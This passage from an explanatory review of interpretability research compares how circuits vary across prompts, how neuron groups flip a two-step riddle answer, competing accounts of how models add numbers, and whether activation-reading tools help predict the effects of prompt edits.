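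2. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the head's attention.
3. Remove signals, largest contribution first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become part of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the attention heads that sent them.

The threshold is 2.5 times an even share of attention. For a token that can attend to 16 positions, an even share is about 6%, so the threshold is about 16%.

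Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 prompts with 15 different wordings. In half of them the recipient's name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave"), and in the other half it comes second ("John and Mary … John gave"). They compared the circuits for the prompts that the model answered correctly, and none of the three models used a single circuit throughout:

- GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names. The wording made little difference.
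- Pythia-160M, an open research model of similar size, had a larger number of small groups, which mostly matched the wording.
- In Gemma 2 2B, two prompts with the same wording or the same order had circuits almost as different as two prompts chosen at random.

In GPT-2 small, the two groups share one of the original name movers, head 9 in layer 9, but it receives different signals in each. When the recipient's name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". This signal is useless when the recipient's name comes first, and the head then relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

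Circuits within a group also differ almost as much as circuits from different groups. In GPT-2 small, the average distance between two circuits with the same name order was 96% to 98% of the average for the whole collection. About half of all pairs share an order, so circuits from different orders were only about 6% further apart than circuits from the same one. Much of the variation is therefore between individual prompts within a group. Some of it may be noise, because a signal near the cutoff can be included in one circuit and left out of the next.

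### Using one version's circuit on another

Differences between circuits would matter less if a circuit found on one kind of prompt still worked on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks:

- naming the right person
- recalling which object is in which box ("The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the")
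- adding numbers
- continuing a repeated sequence

They wrote 32 versions of these tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. One version of the naming task, for example, has three people instead of two.

For each version, they scored every edge (a direct connection between two components) on 600 prompts and kept the 5% with the highest average scores. They then tested this circuit on 200 new prompts from its own version and on prompts from other versions of the same task. A transfer failed if the circuit's faithfulness fell short of the other version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The results cover three models, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

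| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total mostly reflects the box task, which supplies three-quarters of the pairs. Circuits transferred less well than the total suggests on the task of naming the right person, and much better on repeated sequences, so how well they transfer probably depends on the task.

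One-way transfer was the most common result, possibly because one version requires everything the other does and more, so the larger circuit works for both. The failures could be severe. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

For each pair of circuits, Rai and colleagues also measured the fraction of edges in either circuit that appeared in both. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Counting shared edges is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a circuit transfers.

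In another experiment, they mixed addition prompts with box prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the scores of the circuits found for each task alone. Yet neither of those separate circuits worked on the other task, and nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of them. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms, which the faithfulness score did not reveal. So the 87% for the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't show whether the model used one mechanism for all 15 templates. Rai and colleagues recommend sorting prompts into groups with similar edge scores before looking for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

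### Components that every task uses

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They studied six tasks, including naming the right person, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion weights. For each prompt, they listed the 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) that mattered most to the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components listed for at least half of 1,000 prompts. In the median case, 88.6% of the components listed for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

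Most of these components were not specific to the task, so this is weaker evidence for generalising from one prompt than it seems. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit, accuracy on the task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated the circuits of other tasks, because the circuits were so similar. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen of these were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

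High overlap between prompts is therefore weak evidence of a shared method, because prompts for unrelated tasks also overlap heavily. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's circuit for naming the right person also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani point out that the model might need those heads for every task.

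The results for individual MLP neurons were almost the reverse. Only 3.9% of the neurons on a prompt's list belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating that circuit reduced accuracy on its own task by 29.4 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. Naming the right person was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons. If the same is true of transcoder features, most of the features in a graph like the one for Dallas will be missing from the graph for another prompt, even when the task is the same.

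The exact figures depend on the method used to score components. With a second method, median component reuse was 78.4% and the gap in accuracy was 5.4 points. The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23. This was lower than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits for different tasks.

### Heads that copy the wrong answer

A behaviour can also depend on both general and specific components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of language models to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when those words are irrelevant. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" may give "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence.

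Earlier researchers found heads whose ablation reduces this effect, and concluded that they were largely specific to one relation, such as the one between countries and capitals. Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for such heads on each of 19 relations separately and once on a mixture of relations, keeping 80 of the model's 1,024 heads each time. The set from the mixture shared an average of 33 heads with the set from a single relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

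Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the mixture's 80 heads appeared in at least one of the single-relation searches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 63 of the 80 would be expected to appear in 19 random selections of 80 heads between them.

The ablations are more convincing. A score of 1 means that an ablation exactly cancels the effect of the irrelevant sentence. Ablating the mixture's heads scored 1.46 on average, and ablating the heads found for the relation in question scored 1.40. Ablating heads that the single-relation searches rarely found scored only 0.08. A set of heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation, and somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones. All these scores come only from prompts on which the irrelevant sentence had a clear effect.

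### Why high reuse is compatible with prompt-specific circuits

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | What gets into a circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Heads that affect the average logit difference, plus backups | One circuit of 26 heads |
| Franco and colleagues | Signals | Signals removed to bring a head's attention below 2.5 times an even share | Circuits differ from prompt to prompt |
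| Rai and colleagues | Edges | Top 5% by average score over 600 prompts | 43 of 136 pairs transfer both ways |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP layers | Top 10% on a prompt, for at least half of the prompts | 88.6% median reuse |
| Zheng and Shi | Heads | Top 80 in a search over many prompts | 33 of 80 shared with the average relation |

GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers in total. Franco and colleagues count 10,296 possible edges between them and 658,944 possible combinations of an edge and a direction, so two prompts can easily share most of their heads but few of their signals. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their heads and MLP layers, prompts with different templates looked similar. Comparing edges separated the templates more clearly, and comparing signals separated them most clearly.

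Measured reuse also depends on the threshold. Suppose that half the prompts for a task use components A, B and C, and the other half use A, D and E. Each component appears on at least half of the prompts, so under Li and Subramani's rule all five belong to the task's circuit. Reuse is then 100%, even though two prompts from different halves share only A. If a component had to appear on every prompt, only A would qualify and reuse would fall to a third.

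When Li and Subramani applied that stricter rule, mean reuse fell to 38.5%, so a reuse of 88.6% is compatible with the groups that Franco and colleagues found. The drop doesn't prove that Li and Subramani's prompts fall into groups, because the stricter rule also excludes a component that narrowly misses the top 10% on one prompt in a thousand.

### From one trace to the next prompt

Suppose we have traced "Mary" in GPT-2 small and want to know about "When Anna and Peter went to the park, Peter gave a ball to". The wording and the order of the names are nearly the same, so we can reasonably expect the name movers to attend to "Anna" for similar reasons. This expectation rests mostly on findings from thousands of other prompts, since the trace of "Mary" doesn't show how much circuits vary. If we put Peter's name first, we should still expect head 9 in layer 9 to take part, but using different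 cues. If we add a third person, the old circuit may well fail, since circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction for 18 of the 21 pairs of versions of this task. In Gemma 2 2B, we would have little confidence about the signals even if the wording were identical.

One trace therefore supports broad claims about other prompts better than detailed ones. Many of the same heads and MLP layers will probably matter on another prompt for the same task, but this is a weak claim because they might also matter on an unrelated prompt. Claims about which components are connected, and what information passes between them, are hypotheses until someone repeats the intervention on new prompts.

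Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron on 50 questions from the capitals task. Their experiment supports a claim about how the model answers such questions in general, which the trace of "Austin" alone could not support.

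## When one behaviour has several explanations: a film riddle and two-digit addition

When Arora and colleagues changed one neuron, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". An experiment like this shows that the neuron can influence the answer, but not whether other neurons could do the same. Researchers who accept the result may still disagree about what the neuron computes.

### The Lion King riddle

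One example comes from Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the American startup Goodfire published in October 2026. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. Goodfire used an attribution graph to identify a group of 18 neurons related to the film. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba".

The riddle takes two steps, first to Simba and then to Scar. Without the 18 neurons, the model seems to stop at Simba, much as Gemma 2 2B stopped at "Texas" when Lin inhibited its "capital" features. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" was 24% without these neurons, but 91% when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead.

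The riddle illustrates a broader claim by Cammarata, who argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current models have one main job. He estimates this share at about 90% for Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range separately. He calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

A companion paper on a different Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of it. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they tested. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

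Even if all 18 neurons deserve the label "Lion King", we wouldn't know whether the model needed all of them, or whether 18 others would have done as well. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has a similar worry about the whole approach, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. He thinks researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it.

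### Testing every subset

In a small, single-author preprint, Yavuz examines how much of such a group is necessary. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so the study does not test Goodfire's own neurons. It uses three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test exhaustively.

Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question that a model could answer, the experiment ran as follows:

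1. Ask only about the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and store the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer "Simba".
2. Find 12 neurons whose stored activations, when copied into the full question, do the most to reduce the *margin*, which is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba".
3. Copy in the stored activations for every possible subset of the 12. Each neuron is either in the subset or out of it, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 subsets.
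4. Record which subsets flip the answer by making the margin negative.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| All 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 random neurons flip the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Median smallest subset, over all flipped questions | 4 neurons | 2 neurons | 2 neurons |
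| Two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

So the full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two sets of neurons with none in common could each change the answer, so two researchers could have correctly reported entirely different sets.

Simple addition may be enough to explain the result, without two separate mechanisms in these models. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 logit when patched. If the margin is 2.5, patching any three neurons flips the answer. That gives 220 minimal subsets, and we can divide the 12 neurons into four that do not overlap. If the margin is 9.5, it takes ten neurons, and any two groups of ten share at least eight. Only the margin differs between the two cases, so the same description, "twelve neurons that each contribute 1 logit", covers both.

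Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, although the subsets' actual effects were somewhat smaller than the sums. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight. For the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, the four small subsets that Yavuz checked by letting the model write out its answer all contained the same two neurons.

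### What the neurons contribute

Patching the 12 neurons raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7, which suggests that the neurons carry the information "Simba". Activations from the matching first step reduced the margin between the two answers by 152% to 189% of its original size in the median case, and activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced it by about 85% to 92%. About half the effect may therefore come from disrupting the route to "Scar", regardless of which activations are patched in.

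A disrupted model may fall back on "Simba" by itself. All three models got nearly all the separate facts right but combined them correctly for only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions, and their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer. For example, they might answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. The intervention thus pushes a model towards an error it already tends to make, which is probably one reason why so few neurons are enough.

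Other errors seem to require changes to more neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to alter many neurons to make a model misstate a fact. Generally, these neurons represent ideas related to the fact, and the model recalls it by several paths. The paths are then all part of how the model works, and a complete explanation would list every one. Two accounts that each describe one path are incomplete, but both may be true.

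The groups Yavuz found were at least specific to their questions. When the question was reworded, the effects of the same subsets ranked in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.98. On a different two-step question, patching the group from that question's own first step reduced the margin by only 9% to 18%.

### A group that passes the usual controls

Yavuz's other experiment is more troubling for anyone who relies on random controls. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question by how much the margin fell when their activations were set to zero. The groups passed every usual check:

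- Zeroing the 12 neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.
- The effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly.
- The effects carried over to reworded questions, and a group chosen on the original questions also reduced the margin on ten new ones, by 24%.

When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with the values they take on *other* capital questions, the margin barely changed. The neurons were active at nearly the same level every time: their median magnitude was 2.53, and they typically differed from their own average by only 0.12. Without this test, a researcher might reasonably have called them "capital neurons".

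The neurons therefore work much like the constant in a formula. The model relies on them, so setting them to zero harms its performance, but they don't determine whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm. The effect carried over so well to new questions because the neurons contribute in the same way to all of them. Good transfer here resulted from the neurons' irrelevance to the particular question, though we would normally count it in an explanation's favour.

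A control with random neurons cannot reveal this mistake because most of them do not supply a large constant. The mistake showed up when the same neurons were given values from other prompts of the same kind. Yavuz recommends reporting this test along with the model's original margin and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer. Goodfire does not state in its public essay how it removed the 18 neurons, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop from 91% to 24% would remain under the stricter test.

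All these results come from small models and at most 11 questions per model. The experiments intervened only at the last token, and each used a single draw of random neurons. Neurons outside the chosen 12 might also have flipped the answers. The finding that disjoint subsets exist is fairly secure, since one example is enough to show it, but the proportions could easily differ in a larger study.

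### Three accounts of 36 + 59

The riddle leaves open which neurons to include in an explanation. With addition, researchers have given different descriptions of the computation itself.

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature responds to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to the first number appears as a stripe, one that responds to the total as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a particular pair of last digits as regularly spaced dots.

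The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the total, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for totals near 92. The other handles the last digits. A *lookup* feature, active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, leads to features for totals that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The lookup feature was also active in text that contains no written sum. In some journal citations, for instance, the model can work out the publication year by adding the volume number to the year the journal started. Even in such cases, replacing the features for "6 and 9" with those for "9 and 9" shifted the model's predictions by the amount that arithmetic implies.

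Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied neurons in four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They describe the models' method as a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the logits of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might promote results between 150 and 180, and another might promote even results. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them raise the logit of 158. In a test of this account, ablating the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem reduced accuracy more than ablating other important neurons did.

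The third account appears in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number *n* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. A circle with period *T* places *n* at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*. For example, all numbers ending in 6 are at 216° on the circle with period 10. Together, the steady increase in size and the circular motion form a helix.

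On this account the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, which is why the method is called the *Clock*. If it is 10 o'clock now, it will be 3 o'clock in five hours. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
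| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, if read precisely |

The model does not store an angle as a single number. It stores the cosine and sine, and adding two angles *x* and *y* in this form requires multiplication:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to show that the positions on the helix affect the models' answers. They did not work out exactly how the MLP layers perform the multiplication.

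### Where the accounts agree and where they may conflict

Two of the accounts describe the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain why those accounts differ. We can't rule out that Haiku uses a different method, because nobody outside Anthropic can check it for a helix.

Much of the apparent disagreement is about the unit of description. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that favours totals ending in 5 as a heuristic, but the helix is enough to build one. For a total *s*, cos(36° × (*s* − 5)) is 1 when *s* ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. A neuron that computes this value and is active only above 0.9 will respond to exactly the totals that end in 5. It would be correct to describe this neuron either by the pattern it detects, as one team would, or by the angle it reads, as the other would.

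The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, one estimating the size of the total and the other giving its exact last digit, fit the same account. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring totals are only 3.6° apart, so a rough reading gives an estimate such as "somewhere in the nineties". On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit easy to read.

But a real disagreement remains about how the model gets the last digit of the total from the last digits of the two numbers. A lookup stores the answer for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, while the Clock computes it from the angles. Both methods give the same answer to every sum, so the model's accuracy can't show which one it uses.

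An intervention might show whether the model adds angles or uses a lookup. Suppose we set the activation for the first number to an angle of 234°, halfway between 6 and 7, and leave the 9 at 324°. A model that adds angles should arrive at 198°, halfway between 5 and 6. A model with a lookup has no entry for six and a half, so it should give one of the neighbouring answers or something unrelated. The result might be hard to interpret, because a network could approximate the trigonometry with many overlapping lookups, which would make the difference between the two accounts one of degree.

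The phrase "bag of heuristics" also suggests that the neurons have no common organisation, which the experiments don't establish. Nikankin and colleagues showed that many neurons with simple roles jointly produce the answer. If those neurons all read their patterns from one helix, they do have a common organisation.

### Asking the model how it did the sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in ordinary language, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph contains no such carrying step.

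The two methods would respond differently to an intervention. Suppose we replaced the lookup features for "6 and 9" with features for "6 and 0", and left the estimate of the total at about 92. The school method would have nothing to carry, so it would give 86. The method the graph describes should give the number nearest to 92 that ends in 6, which is 96.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training favoured whatever circuits gave correct totals, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, who nearly always describe carrying. A causal-statistical account thus explains the self-report quite well, without assuming that the model has any access to its own computation.

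Haiku's reply is hardly evidence of whether it carried the 1, because a model would have learned to give that reply whether or not it carried. We can't infer from a mismatch on one sum how often self-reports are wrong. The trace could also be incomplete, since it omits whatever the transcoder failed to capture and doesn't explain attention.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

In a large model, researchers can only compare the explanations that someone has thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation in a fixed class. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

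They treat an explanation as having two parts. The *where* is a circuit, meaning a part of the network. The *what* is an algorithm, here a series of logical steps, together with a rule for translating activations into the 0s and 1s those steps use. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests.

An even smaller network, made up for illustration, shows how two explanations can both fit. It has inputs *a* and *b*, which are 0 or 1, and two neurons:

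- *p* = *a* + *b*
- *q* = 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0

The network computes *p* − 2*q* and outputs 1 if the result is above one half.

| Inputs | *p* | *q* | *p* − 2*q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On one reading, *p* means "at least one input is 1" and *q* means "both inputs are 1", and the output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. On another reading, *p* already holds the answer. A value of 1 means "exactly one input is 1", a value of 0 or 2 means "not exactly one", and the output repeats that answer. Both readings match the network on every input.

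An intervention distinguishes the two readings. Suppose we give the network the inputs 1, 1, but overwrite *p* with 1, its value for the inputs 0, 1. The second reading predicts an output of 1, because it takes a *p* of 1 to mean "exactly one". The network computes 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, as the first reading predicts.

Méloux and colleagues used tests of both kinds. They first looked for circuits in the XOR network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for some 45,500 explanations in all. They then started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithm required. They tried only two algorithms, and each got perfect scores in several places. Testing by intervention rules out some false explanations, as in the illustration, but here more than one explanation remained.

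These explanations conflict, though the accounts of addition may not. Philosophers have long accepted that one event can have several good explanations if they answer different questions or differ in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. If two of their explanations place the same logical step in different neurons, or propose different steps, at most one can describe what the network does.

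### Does the result apply to language models?

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can easily match a network on all of them by accident. An explanation of how a language model adds must fit thousands of sums, which rules out far more candidates. Large models may also be more orderly than tiny ones, since a network with just enough neurons for its task has to use each of them for several purposes. We therefore can't use the count of 45,500 to predict how many explanations there are for "95".

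On the other hand, a larger model contains vastly more possible circuits, and researchers test them far less thoroughly. They typically accept a faithfulness of about 90% on one kind of prompt, whereas Méloux and colleagues required perfect scores. Yavuz also cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which found circuits in large language models that had different structures but were all small and faithful on the same task. In one of them, no single connection was indispensable. The problem seems to occur in larger models too, though nobody knows how large it is there.

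Researchers could respond by holding explanations to a higher standard. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence. In a modest example, Yavuz's control with values from other questions ruled out an explanation that had passed every other check. Such tests can eliminate some explanations but won't necessarily leave only one.

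Another response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the model's behaviour or lets us control it. This is sensible for many purposes. Someone who wants Qwen3-1.7B to answer "Simba" can use whichever four neurons work. But two explanations may agree on every test so far and disagree on the next one, as the two readings of *p* did when we overwrote it. A lookup and a Clock predict the answer to 36 + 59 equally well, but the difference matters to someone who wants to edit the model so that it gets only sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 wrong. A lookup has a separate entry to change for that pair, while a Clock uses the same multiplication for every pair of digits.

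## Whether reading activations helps predict the effect of changing a prompt

When several explanations fit a model's output, one way to choose between them is to test which helps predict what the model will do on a slightly different prompt. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Someone who has only read the conversation and someone who has also looked at the activations can take the same test, so it is useful for comparing explanations from outside the model with those from inside it.

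In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which AI agents look for odd behaviour in a model's answers and then edit the prompt to find the cause.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

For one prompt, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

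CHIVE handles a case like this in four steps:

1. It runs the model 30 times on the prompt, with random sampling. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for each. The agent runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments.
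4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For randomNum, the experiments included these:

| Prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |

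The agent concluded that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, which is a claim only about behaviour. The names probably mislead because functions with such parameters usually return values between the two and Gemma saw many of them in training. CHIVE doesn't test this explanation or identify the components responsible for the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the agents' explanations are likely to be partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and they left out everything in between. The false claims are still plausible, because the agents had thought them worth testing. The researchers also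 removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects did not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

### Three tools for reading activations

The predictor in the main experiment was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and one claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions it could also query one of three tools up to five times.

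An *activation oracle* is a copy of the language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, then add an ordinary question, such as whether a film review is positive. They trained the oracles on about a million examples, some of which required predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

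A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a model's activations in text without being asked a specific question. It consists of two copies of the model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from *z* alone. Training minimises the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖², where *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. This objective does not require the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes that recur across several tokens.

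The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few active features. For each position it chose, the predictor received the 15 most active features with automatically written labels.

### No gain over reading the conversation

The scores below are for the claims about Gemma. Each is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google to check whether the results were specific to Opus.

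| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for the claims about Qwen3-8B and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Changing the number of queries, or the number of token positions per query, did not help either. With a tool, Opus scored between 0.012 lower and 0.004 higher than with the conversation alone, and the margin of error for every difference included zero. Using another model overnight to revise the tools' prompts and settings also brought no improvement.

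The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims. Overall accuracy works out at about 73.5% without the tool and 71.5% with it.

The autoencoder's descriptions helped Opus predict some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so Opus correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect. In another case, a tool needed the name of a channel on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it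 had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

More generally, the descriptions hardly ever connect a cause to its effect. Among 479 true claims, a judge found only three for which the autoencoder had produced an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

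This may be a limitation of the tools or of activations themselves. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains information from whether an oracle can put it into words, so an oracle's failure to answer doesn't show that the model lacks the information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Such an oracle could be accurate without helping a predictor that already has the text.

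### How much the null result covers

The test favours the predictor that only reads text, because every cause in it is something in the prompt. If the names "max" and "min" cause a mistake, for example, Opus can see them there. A prediction is unnecessary in such cases, since a complete investigation costs about two dollars and gives the answer directly. Karvonen and colleagues regard the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its behaviour.

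The study also allowed the predictor only to read activations, because changing an activation and watching the output would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This excluded patching and ablation, which supplied most of the evidence for the traces of "Austin" and "Mary". The study did not test attribution graphs either. These graphs show which features influenced which, information that the descriptions left out, but each graph covers one output token and many of these behaviours extend over whole paragraphs. The result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, but it does not show whether a pathway trace would help.

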